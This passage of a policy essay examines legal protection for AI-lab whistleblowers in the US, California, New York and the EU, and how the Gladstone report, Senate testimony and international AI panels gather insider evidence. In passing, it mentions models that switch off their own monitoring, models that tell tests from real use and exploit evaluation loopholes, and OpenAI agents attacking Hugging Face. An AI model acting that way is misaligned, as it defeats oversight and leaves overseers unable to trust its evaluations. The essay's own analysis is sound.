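An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way for legitimate reasons. Putting this burden on the company helps employees considerably, because the company holds most of the records. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether leaving the retaliation in place would frighten other staff. An employee who wins can recover her lawyers' fees.

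The state's own penalties are much weaker. According to LawAI, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, while a large developer that breaks SB 53's reporting rules can be fined up to $1 million. Even $1 million is small for such a company, which is probably deterred more by the prospect of a damages award and a public trial.

### The federal bill, S. 1792

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), a U.S. Senate bill, would protect far more people. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business, including a bank that uses AI to approve loans as well as a lab that trains models.

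The bill protects reports on two subjects. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security failure that could let someone, including a foreign government, acquire state-of-the-art AI by theft or other means. Aschenbrenner's security memo to OpenAI board members concerned this kind of failure. The bill would probably have protected the memo if he reasonably thought the board members could act on it, but not the document he sent to outside researchers. A model that attacks another company's computers falls outside the definition, because nobody has acquired the model.

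An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The second part covers conduct that breaks no law. It has no threshold of 50 victims and doesn't require the danger to come from a weapon, a crime or a loss of control.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and, if there was no decision within 180 days, could usually take the case to a federal jury. The remedies would be reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. No contract could waive these rights, so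 a company couldn't use an NDA or a private arbitration clause to defeat a claim. The bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might cover a company that excludes its critics from share sales.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it. His office announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support, but Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), an unofficial tracker, showed no further action by June 2026. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons then proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists an amendment by the two senators, number 6115, as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could take it up later. Neither the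 bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December 2026. If S. 1792 doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Congress could also weaken California's whistleblower protections. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 yields to federal law where the two conflict. Staff could lose some of SB 53's protection if such a draft passed without a whistleblower exception or an equally strong federal replacement.

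### Europe and New York

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many kinds of EU law. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer retaliation. To be protected, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. She is generally not liable for revealing a secret if she reasonably thinks this is necessary to expose the breach.

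The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, extends the EU whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the act. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for that protection. The Commission began enforcing rules under the act on the same day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

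People can report directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the most general models. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, reports that the Office's online tool launched at the end of November 2025 and that employees, contractors, shareholders and managers are among those who may use it. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their names. For the tool's first eight months, the directive did not protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act unless the same facts also breached another law on the directive's list. An engineer in San Francisco can probably use the tool if her employer provides models in Europe, but she would have trouble using a European country's employment law to challenge a dismissal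 in the United States.

Unlike the American laws, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. A person may go public if she has reported to the authorities and they took no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. She may go public without reporting to them first if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger, or that a report to the authorities would bring retaliation or be unlikely to succeed.

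New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has safety and reporting duties similar to SB 53's but no whistleblower chapter. AI staff there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, which is broader than California's in two ways. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. According to LawAI, a risk of significant harm to one person can be enough. Employees can report to Congress and its members, among others, but must normally try to tell their employer first. Once the RAISE Act's duties apply in January 2027, employees will also be able to report violations of them.

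### The trade secret immunity

A law against retaliation doesn't necessarily stop a company from suing over its secrets. Congress partly addressed this in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. Under 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), people are immune from federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal.

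This immunity also covers contractors and consultants, and it applies even if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Employers must mention it in confidentiality agreements. If they don't, they can't claim extra damages or lawyers' fees from the employee in a federal trade secret case. The law's most useful protection for a worried researcher is probably the one for talking to a lawyer. An employee who isn't sure of her position can safely show the secret to a lawyer first, provided her purpose is to report a suspected violation.

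But the provision mentions only liability under trade secret law. A company may still argue that an employee broke her NDA, and she would need another law, such as SB 53, to answer that claim. She may also have to prove that she took the documents to report wrongdoing. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had taken company documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal court in Massachusetts refused his request to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because the record didn't yet show whether he had taken all of them for that purpose. A researcher is therefore in a much better position if she copies one test report than if she downloads a whole folder.

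### Risks that break no law

Whistleblower laws often protect only reports of illegal conduct, which makes them easier to apply because a judge can compare what the employee described with a statute. If an employee reports conduct that is legal but dangerous, the judge has to decide whether her belief in the danger was reasonable, and AI experts disagree widely about which dangers are real.

Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear, for example, whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and told a government body. Under SB 53, a covered employee would have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at one company might well fall short of that. An employee not covered by SB 53 would have needed to point to a law that the company had already broken.

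The threshold requires people to estimate the size of a disaster that hasn't happened. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not count, and that hundreds of deaths might not count either if they occurred in separate incidents. Cyberattacks directed by a human are excluded however much harm they do. An employee who reads this carefully may decide not to report the kind of concern the law was meant to bring out.

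The phrase "substantial and specific danger" in S. 1792 comes from the law that protects federal employees. Courts applying it have asked how likely the harm is, how soon it could come and how serious it would be. A researcher who has watched a particular model switch off its own monitoring would have a good chance of passing this test, but one who fears that AI in general will one day escape human control would probably fail.

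The bill also requires that the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want to delete these words, which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They fear that an employee would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any cosmetic measure. They somewhat overstate the difficulty, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe that they are reporting a violation. The employee would have to show that her view of the response was reasonable, which is easier than showing that it was correct. Still, a researcher often doesn't know what management did with her warning, so the words could discourage her from reporting early.

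Protection also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on a report. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The trade secret immunity is little help in such cases because it requires a suspected violation of law. If a covered employee tells the attorney general about a lawful catastrophic risk, SB 53 protects her from retaliation, but a court might have to decide whether the lab could still sue her under federal trade secret law.

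### One test result and six recipients

Suppose a safety researcher at a large San Francisco lab runs a test in which the lab's newest model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. A week later, the lab announces that its tests found no such ability. The result is unpublished, and she has signed an NDA. She is probably a covered employee under SB 53. The law forbids labs from making false statements about catastrophic risk, and she has reasonable cause to believe that her lab made one.

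If she tells her manager, SB 53 and California's general whistleblower law both protect her. She could use the anonymous channel instead. The lab might explain that a later test with better safeguards gave a different result, and then she would have lost nothing by asking.

The state attorney general is the safest outside recipient for a report. SB 53 names the office, and the trade secret immunity applies if an employee discloses the information in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of law. The lab can't rely on an NDA to stop her. A false statement by the lab would break the law, so the attorney general can investigate and seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

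It is uncertain whether the law protects a lab employee who reports to a member of Congress. A member probably counts as a federal official under the trade secret immunity, but may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law protects testimony to a public body that is holding a hearing or inquiry, so answering a committee's formal questions is safer for her than privately calling one senator. If the lab's shares trade publicly and she reasonably believes that it deceived investors, Sarbanes-Oxley protects a report to any member of Congress. The bill S. 1792 would remove most of the doubt by protecting her if she reported a danger that she reasonably believed the lab was mishandling.

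No American law described here protects her if she gives the result to an **author on an expert panel**, such as a professor writing a chapter of an international report. The professor has no authority over her or the lab and is usually not an American official. The lab could dismiss her and sue her under both the NDA and trade secret law. Such panels exist partly to study dangers the law has not yet addressed, so this gap deprives them of evidence they especially need. She can still discuss published research and suggest questions for the panel to ask the lab.

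Whether an employee can give a test result to an **evaluator** depends on what the lab allows. If the lab has hired the evaluator to review this model and lets staff share test results, she has permission to hand it over. If the lab has left this test out of the review, whistleblower law doesn't give her permission to share the result. SB 53 also doesn't protect an evaluator who receives it anyway, and the lab can end that evaluator's access.

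Going to a **journalist** is the fastest way for her to reach the public, but it has the least legal protection. LawAI notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even in extreme cases of imminent danger, and S. 1792 doesn't protect it either. If she worked in the lab's Paris office and the false statement breached the AI Act, the directive would protect her in going to the press under certain conditions, such as after the authorities had failed to act.

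Her legal protection depends as much on her job as on whom she tells. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not protect any of the six conversations. If she worked on the product team and the lab had made no public statement, she might have no violation to report, and California law might not protect her even when she spoke to her manager.

### Proposals for wider protection, and the case against

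Sayidali and colleagues support S. 1792 but also want Congress to forbid contracts that discourage reporting, since the bill's bar on waiving its protections helps only people who have already decided to speak. They cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which found that broad NDAs deter staff even when no court would enforce them, because staff don't know they are unenforceable. SB 53 already contains such a ban for covered employees, which Congress could use as a model. Sayidali and colleagues also want protection for outside testers whom labs don't pay, and an explicit rule that taking away equity counts as retaliation.

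Longer proposals by Gitau and colleagues, who include the same three people, use self-reported pay figures to estimate that the median total pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only salary, even double back pay would roughly replace what such an engineer had lost, leaving little as a deterrent. The proposals would include equity in the bill's definition of back pay.

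They would also cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, including evaluators' staff. S. 1792 as written would stop an evaluator from punishing its own employee for a report to Congress, but would not stop the lab from punishing the evaluator. Their other proposals include a presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, protection for workers whose visas depend on their employer, fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and prison terms for managers who retaliate deliberately.

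Their boldest proposal is to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when danger is imminent and serious. They call this unprecedented in the United States, although federal employees already have something close to it. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for Robert MacLean, an air marshal who had told a reporter that the government was cancelling security missions on flights.

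There is a reasonable case for narrower protection. LawAI concedes one argument for SB 53's limits, that staff who manage serious risks are best placed to judge them and so should make better-informed reports. Secrecy also has a safety purpose. A journalist who receives the biological test result may not know which details would help an attacker, and the researcher's colleagues in other departments may not know either. If every employee could lawfully take such results to the press, a lab might show them to fewer people, leaving fewer people to notice mistakes. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could also exploit the presumption of retaliation by filing a report first. The company could rebut the presumption, but perhaps only after an expensive dispute.

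These arguments are much stronger against public disclosure than against reports to officials. California's attorney general already receives secrets from covered employees and has to weigh the risks before passing them on. A contractor who ran the same test would give the office the same information, so excluding her does little for security. Gitau and colleagues also wouldn't give the panel's author his own protected channel. A researcher could rely on their public disclosure rule only if she met its conditions and a court agreed that a private conversation with a professor counted as public disclosure.

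## Unnamed lab staff in a report for the US State Department, and named witnesses in the Senate

Some lab staff warned the American government on condition of anonymity, well before California protected anyone for doing so. Their remarks appear in a report that Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, wrote for the US State Department and published on 11 March 2024. Six months later, four people who had left technology companies gave a Senate subcommittee similar warnings under their own names.

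### How Gladstone gathered its evidence

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run Gladstone, began briefing officials in 2021. Many agreed that the risks were serious but said they were another department's job. The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, took more interest. Perrigo (2024) reported in TIME that in October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a study to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract and delivered a 247-page report in February 2024. According to a notice on the first page, the views are the authors' own and not the government's.

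*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) describes thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. These included American, British and Canadian officials, cloud companies, security experts, and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The informal contacts matter because a company can choose whom it sends to a formal meeting. In GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the team already knew the field's main contributors and spoke to lab executives, policy staff, safety researchers and the people building the models, as well as sceptics. Government weapons experts then looked for flaws in the analysis and recommendations.

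Many of the technical researchers spoke only on condition of anonymity, according to a thread by Edouard Harris reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* (2024). Gladstone therefore published their remarks without the speaker's name or company. In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo 2024), Jeremie Harris says many of them expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they went public. They also had legal reasons for caution, because OpenAI's secret exit agreements were still in force and the trade secret immunity for reports to officials probably didn't cover conversations with the staff of a contractor like Gladstone.

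### What the staff said and what Gladstone proposed

One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another said their lab expected AGI fairly soon but had too little in place to contain it. The authors wrote that technical staff at many labs privately doubted their employer could stop a sophisticated attacker from stealing its work. Staff at one lab joked that its poor security did more for the AI of America's adversaries than the adversaries did. An expert with "direct knowledge" of one lab thought it was gaming its safety tests, which a developer can do by adjusting a model to pass questions known in advance.

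In December 2023 the authors asked a handful of lab researchers how likely a catastrophe was in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4 to 20%. Egan, in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, notes that the report calls these estimates informal and probably biased. They are also hard to score afterwards. Egan describes a question about an AI incident that could lead to "global and irreversible effects", while Edouard Harris's thread describes one about ending up "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome, which could happen without anyone noticing.

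Gladstone recommended temporary safeguards and export controls, then a new federal agency to license the most advanced models, and eventually an international agreement. It also recommended that Congress ban training any model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Perrigo that the limit on training was "extremely unlikely to be adopted".

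Mowshowitz supported the general plan but thought its limits were far too strict. The report's figures would have forbidden training above 10^25 operations, and GPT-4, which was already on sale, had used about twice that according to an outside estimate. Someone replying on the report's behalf said the numbers were only examples, as the text stated in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected people to treat the numbers as a proposal anyway.

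### What readers could not check

A complaint about containment is much stronger evidence when it comes from the engineer responsible for containment than from a colleague who heard about it secondhand. Readers of the report usually couldn't tell which kind of source a complaint came from, and they couldn't ask the lab for its side because they didn't know which lab it was. When The Washington Times (2024) asked about the security problems that June, the authors still would not match problems to companies, to protect their sources. Google DeepMind replied in general terms that it took security seriously, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond. No company had to answer a specific charge, and any lab with good security shared the blame with the rest.

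The choice of remarks is harder to defend. Mowshowitz, who already believed most of what the report says about the labs, thought it would not convince an informed sceptic. He counted remarks from three people, out of about 200, in its discussion of whether labs were ready for a loss of control. A sceptic could reasonably assume that these were the three most worried people, quoted on their biggest worries. He wanted to know what share of those asked thought their lab was unprepared.

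Gladstone could probably have published that figure safely. The 200 included officials and outside experts, so the number of lab employees may have been much smaller. Readers would have learned a lot from knowing how many lab staff Gladstone interviewed, how many of them worked on safety and how many raised each concern, and these numbers would not have exposed anyone. Naming the companies would have been riskier, because safety teams were small and a manager might have recognised a former colleague's complaint.

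### The authors' ties

The report's third author, Mark Beall, had by then left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC (a group that may raise and spend unlimited money on American elections). The super PAC launched the same day as the report and planned to raise millions of dollars to promote AI safety laws. VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* questioned the timing. Jeremie Harris replied that the super PAC was entirely independent of Gladstone and that Gladstone had no part in choosing the date. He added that the State Department had wanted neutral technical analysis, and that Gladstone had no outside funding and no affiliation with anyone with a stake in the result.

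That reply addresses Gladstone's money better than Beall's position. Beall had helped write a report calling for new laws, and he was now raising funds to campaign for such laws. He may have started the group because of what he learned from the interviews, but readers who could not see the interviews had to trust what he selected from them. Gladstone also had a commercial interest, since it sells briefings to government and the report recommends spending more on educating officials about AI. The brothers had a tie to the industry too, because they had taken an earlier company through the start-up programme Y Combinator when Sam Altman ran it. They cited this as evidence that they wished the industry well.

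Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, made a much weaker criticism. She pointed out that Edouard Harris had once described as deep and interesting the question of the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI that destroys humanity in order to make paperclips. This shows that he already took extreme risks seriously, but it doesn't show that he misreported what lab staff told him.

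### Saunders and Toner under oath

Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing on 17 September 2024. One witness, William Saunders, had spent three years at OpenAI as a safety researcher and had signed the Right to Warn letter. Another, Helen Toner, had sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and he returned within days. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, also testified. All four were under oath, so unlike Gladstone's unnamed sources, they risked prosecution for perjury if they deliberately lied.

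The most specific inside information in the written statements was about security. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Gladstone had reported similar worries, but Saunders named a company and a model, so OpenAI could have answered him directly, and senators knew what job he had done there.

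Saunders's testimony makes Gladstone's account of security more believable, though perhaps by less than it seems. He worked at OpenAI for nearly all of the period when Gladstone held its interviews. Readers can't find out whether he was one of its sources, and if he was, the two accounts partly come from the same person.

He didn't say what the weaknesses were, when they existed or whether OpenAI had fixed them. Technical details might have helped a thief, but dates probably would not have. He also said that OpenAI had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour, without naming a test it had rushed. Some of his warnings didn't depend on inside knowledge. He told senators that o1, a new model OpenAI had announced seven months after he resigned, could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

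*Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) contained even less about particular events. Toner described no incident and did not explain why the directors had dismissed Altman. She devoted one sentence to what she had learned on the board, "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She drew mostly on her many contacts in the industry. She wrote that people at the leading labs took human-level AI seriously, that some expected it within one to three years, and that at some companies the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do.

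*Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records that Senator Blumenthal asked Toner what lay behind her sentence about guardrails, after acknowledging limits on what she could discuss. She answered with incidents that journalists had already reported. In one, Microsoft gave tens of thousands of users in India access to GPT-4 without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. This seems to be the release that Daniel Kokotajlo had complained about in June. A press report becomes somewhat more credible when a former director repeats it under oath, but Toner was careful to present it as a press report.

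Senator Josh Hawley asked Toner about her earlier statement that Altman had given the board inaccurate information on safety processes. She agreed to elaborate as far as she could "without breaching any confidentiality obligations", but did not say what those obligations were. Hawley also read out Altman's testimony that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner's answer gave useful advice without revealing a secret. She said that one could accurately describe the company that way, but that the real question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

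Saunders said more about how OpenAI made decisions. He said it often agreed release dates with customers before deciding how much safety work to do, and that it resisted security measures that would slow its researchers. He also described the exit agreement, but not the confidentiality terms that still bound him. He wanted a clear contact point in government and protection for people who report dangers when no law has been broken. Mitchell said she had taught herself to tell when reporting a concern would breach an NDA, and suggested an agency that staff could call with a hypothetical question.

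### Whether testimony to Congress overrides a contract

Most witnesses at hearings like this one are invited and can decline. An invited witness who reveals confidential information does so voluntarily, so the lab can argue that she broke her NDA. No general federal law protects private-sector staff from that claim. Witnesses usually have a strong defence against defamation suits over what they tell a legislature, but that defence is little help against a complaint that they revealed something true.

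Sarbanes-Oxley and other narrower laws help only in some cases. The federal trade secret immunity requires the disclosure to be confidential, so it is poorly suited to a public hearing. A researcher with secret evidence of a violation is better protected if she gives it privately to a committee's staff than if she reveals it in public testimony.

A subpoena is a legal order. Arnold & Porter's *Congressional Witnesses Must Appear to Invoke the Fifth* (2026) explains that people who receive one generally may not ignore it, though they keep their constitutional and common-law privileges, such as the right not to incriminate themselves. A private NDA is not such a privilege, so a lab would have trouble persuading a court to punish someone for answering a question that Congress had ordered her to answer. Many NDAs also make an exception for disclosures the law requires. A witness has less protection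 for anything she volunteers beyond the question.

A willing witness can ask the committee to subpoena her for this reason, which is called a friendly subpoena. Congress seldom enforces subpoenas against people who resist, partly because it depends on the executive branch to prosecute them or on a court to order them to comply. This matters less when the witness wants to testify and needs the subpoena mainly as a defence. Outside evaluators with NDAs can also ask for a friendly subpoena, including METR, whose president testified to the Senate in September 2026.

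### Effects on policy

Gladstone's report had little visible effect. In June 2024 the State Department told The Washington Times that the work was "just one of many sources" it might use. The department did not answer Perrigo's question about whether it had added AI to the risks it monitors. Congress has created neither the licensing agency nor the limit on training. The report may still have influenced officials in private.

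The hearing is more clearly connected to later legislation. S. 1792, the AI whistleblower bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced eight months later, would protect people who report dangers even when no law has been broken, as Saunders had asked. Three of its five co-sponsors, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar and Marsha Blackburn, had questioned the witnesses. But Grassley had written to Altman about OpenAI's agreements more than six weeks before the hearing, and the Right to Warn letter had already complained that existing law covered only illegal conduct. The witnesses probably strengthened support for an idea that senators were already considering. Congress has not yet passed the bill.

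## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel

Gladstone asked readers to trust its selection of remarks from people it would not name. Two international bodies now advise many more governments, and they name their contributors and rely mostly on published evidence. The International AI Safety Report let AI companies comment on drafts, and the UN's scientific panel on AI includes company employees.

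### How experts write and review the safety report

World leaders called for the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, to give governments a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a scientist who endorsed the Right to Warn letter, chairs it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in February. More than 100 experts contributed, most as advisers or reviewers. Just over 30 people wrote the text, led by Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads.

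The writers come mostly from universities, think tanks and research institutes, and none lists a frontier lab as an employer. The closest to a lab insider is probably Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, which tests labs' models as a third party. One chapter lead, Ben Bucknall, had earlier surveyed safety researchers about the access they needed to private models, so the team knew the problem of missing information first-hand.

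Outside specialists read early drafts. The writers then sent a combined draft to an Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to organisations from industry and civil society. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the panel's members. The published list of nominators includes China, the European Union and the UN, but not the United States, home to most of the frontier labs. The panel gave only technical feedback and did not endorse any policy.

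Eighteen companies reviewed the draft. They included four frontier labs (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) and the large technology firms Microsoft, IBM, Naver, LG AI Research and G42. The others were Advai, Cohere, Deloitte, Digital Umuganda, Domyn, Harmony Intelligence, Hugging Face, HumAIn and Qhala. xAI is not on the list. About 30 civil society organisations also commented, although one of them, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry.

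No reviewer had a veto. The writers had to consider comments but incorporated them only "where appropriate". They jointly had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility. OpenAI could tell the writers that a sentence about its models was wrong, but it could not make them delete it. In practice a lab has more influence than these rules give it, because if the only organisation that holds the data calls a figure out of date, the writers can't easily check and will probably soften the sentence. The acknowledgements name the companies but don't show what each one asked the writers to change.

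The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs the report's secretariat with Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. Some AI Security Institute staff may well know test results that the writers could not use.

Readers can spot some lab ties from the affiliations printed beside the contributors' names. An affiliation shows where someone works now but not their shares, grants, consulting work or previous jobs, and two of the writers are listed only as "Independent". About 70 informal reviewers are listed without affiliations. They include Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, and David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee, who both testified to the Senate in 2024. Informal reviewers had no authority over the text, so this omission does little harm, but it would be useful to know the writers' financial ties and previous jobs.

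### Evidence that depends on the companies' word

Bengio and colleagues describe the report as a synthesis of existing research, though they also drew on new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for their scenarios and forecasts. Much of the evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that make them, including pre-release test results, analyses of how attackers misuse their products, and safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage risks. A synthesis like this can't easily include unpublished results.

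The second edition covers developments since the first, in January 2025, and came out five months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may choose measures that don't work, but those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Confidentiality makes the wait longer. If a lab finds a danger in an unreleased model and publishes the result months later, the finding may not appear in an annual report until the following year.

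A claim near the front of the report shows how much readers have to take on trust. Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Readers can confirm that companies announced this, but they can't repeat the tests on the pre-release models. The sentence also leaves out who did the testing, what the testers asked the models to do, and how close the results came to the companies' own limits.

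A company has less reason to invent such a result than a flattering one, so the claim is fairly credible. However, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) argues that labs hype their models even when the news is alarming, by presenting failures of testing and oversight as startling machine behaviour. The paper is about agent incidents, and its argument is weaker for a weapons test that led a company to restrict its own product. A more serious problem is that readers learn nothing about companies that made no such announcement, which may have ruled the danger out or may not have looked for it.

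Two items further down the same list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues do warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This warning concerns whether the tests work. They address whether companies report the tests fully in their discussion of information asymmetries between developers and policymakers, which a policymaker who reads only the list would miss. The neighbouring claim, about criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, is better worded because it starts with its source ("Security analyses by AI companies indicate").

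### What a contributor bound by an NDA can still do

Some people who contribute to such reports know things they aren't allowed to disclose. Suppose a reviewer who works at a lab reads in a draft that no AI model can carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. She knows that an unreleased model at her lab did so last week, but she can't mention it. If another company has published a similar result, she can send the writers a link. If nobody has, she can suggest that they write "no publicly known model", which is accurate whatever unreleased models can do. She can also ask her employer to publish the result or to let her brief the writers in confidence, though they could not cite what she told them. Failing that, she can decline to comment.

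Correcting errors can reveal confidential information, because the writers can also learn from what a reviewer leaves alone. Suppose the draft estimates the computing power that a reviewer's lab used to train a model, and the writers think the estimate has an even chance of being roughly right. She corrects several other figures but not this one. If she would always correct a wrong figure, the writers can infer from her silence that the estimate is roughly right, and she has revealed a trade secret. Even if she would correct a wrong figure only half the time, her silence raises their confidence from 50% to about 67%.

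She can avoid this by choosing a rule for her comments that doesn't depend on what she knows. If she corrects only what public sources contradict, and tells the writers so, her silence gives away no secrets, because a well-read outsider would have made the same corrections. She could also refuse to comment on any computing figure, but that works only if she refuses every time, including when she has nothing to hide. METR follows the same logic when it asks its staff to avoid saying that no lab has a given capability.

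A writer is in a more awkward position than a reviewer because the finished text carries her name. The safety report has a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, so a writer who privately knows that a sentence is out of date doesn't have to vouch for it. But governments will still read it and may act on it.

### The UN panel and its rules on interests

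The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, representing neither a government nor an employer. The panel must publish one report a year that informs policy without prescribing it, and may add short thematic briefs. It does not cover military AI.

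More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, UN Secretary-General Guterres explained that the UN's telecommunication agency, its digital office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. He recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. In March the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. Two senior advisers to the safety report, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel, so governments should not treat agreement between the two bodies as two entirely separate opinions.

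The Philippine news outlet Inquirer reported that an American representative complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel's members. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that Ukraine raised a potential conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Both complaints were mainly about influence from governments, which has worried people at UN bodies for at least as long as influence from companies has.

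Diplomats tightened the conflict-of-interest rules while negotiating the resolution. An early draft (UN, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts, but by 17 July the text (UN, 2025) required it. The 24 June draft (UN, 2025) limited the panel to two members of the same nationality. The final resolution also allows no more than two with the same affiliation, and it requires members to keep their disclosures up to date after they join. But diplomats also loosened one rule. The early draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, while the final text refers to interests that may affect impartiality or independence, so it may not cover ties that only look bad.

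The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists at least six people who work for technology companies. Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Silvio Savarese is chief scientist of Salesforce, and Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank. Román Orús co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing and is its chief science officer. Several academics on the panel have also founded or co-founded companies, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud business. Nobody on the list works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

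The limit on shared affiliation doesn't restrict the total number of company employees on the panel. In theory, 20 companies could fill it with two people each, although the Secretary-General also had to balance regions, sexes and disciplines. Serving in a personal capacity frees Barral from having to defend Google's position, but it presumably doesn't release her from her confidentiality agreement or change what she gains if Google does well.

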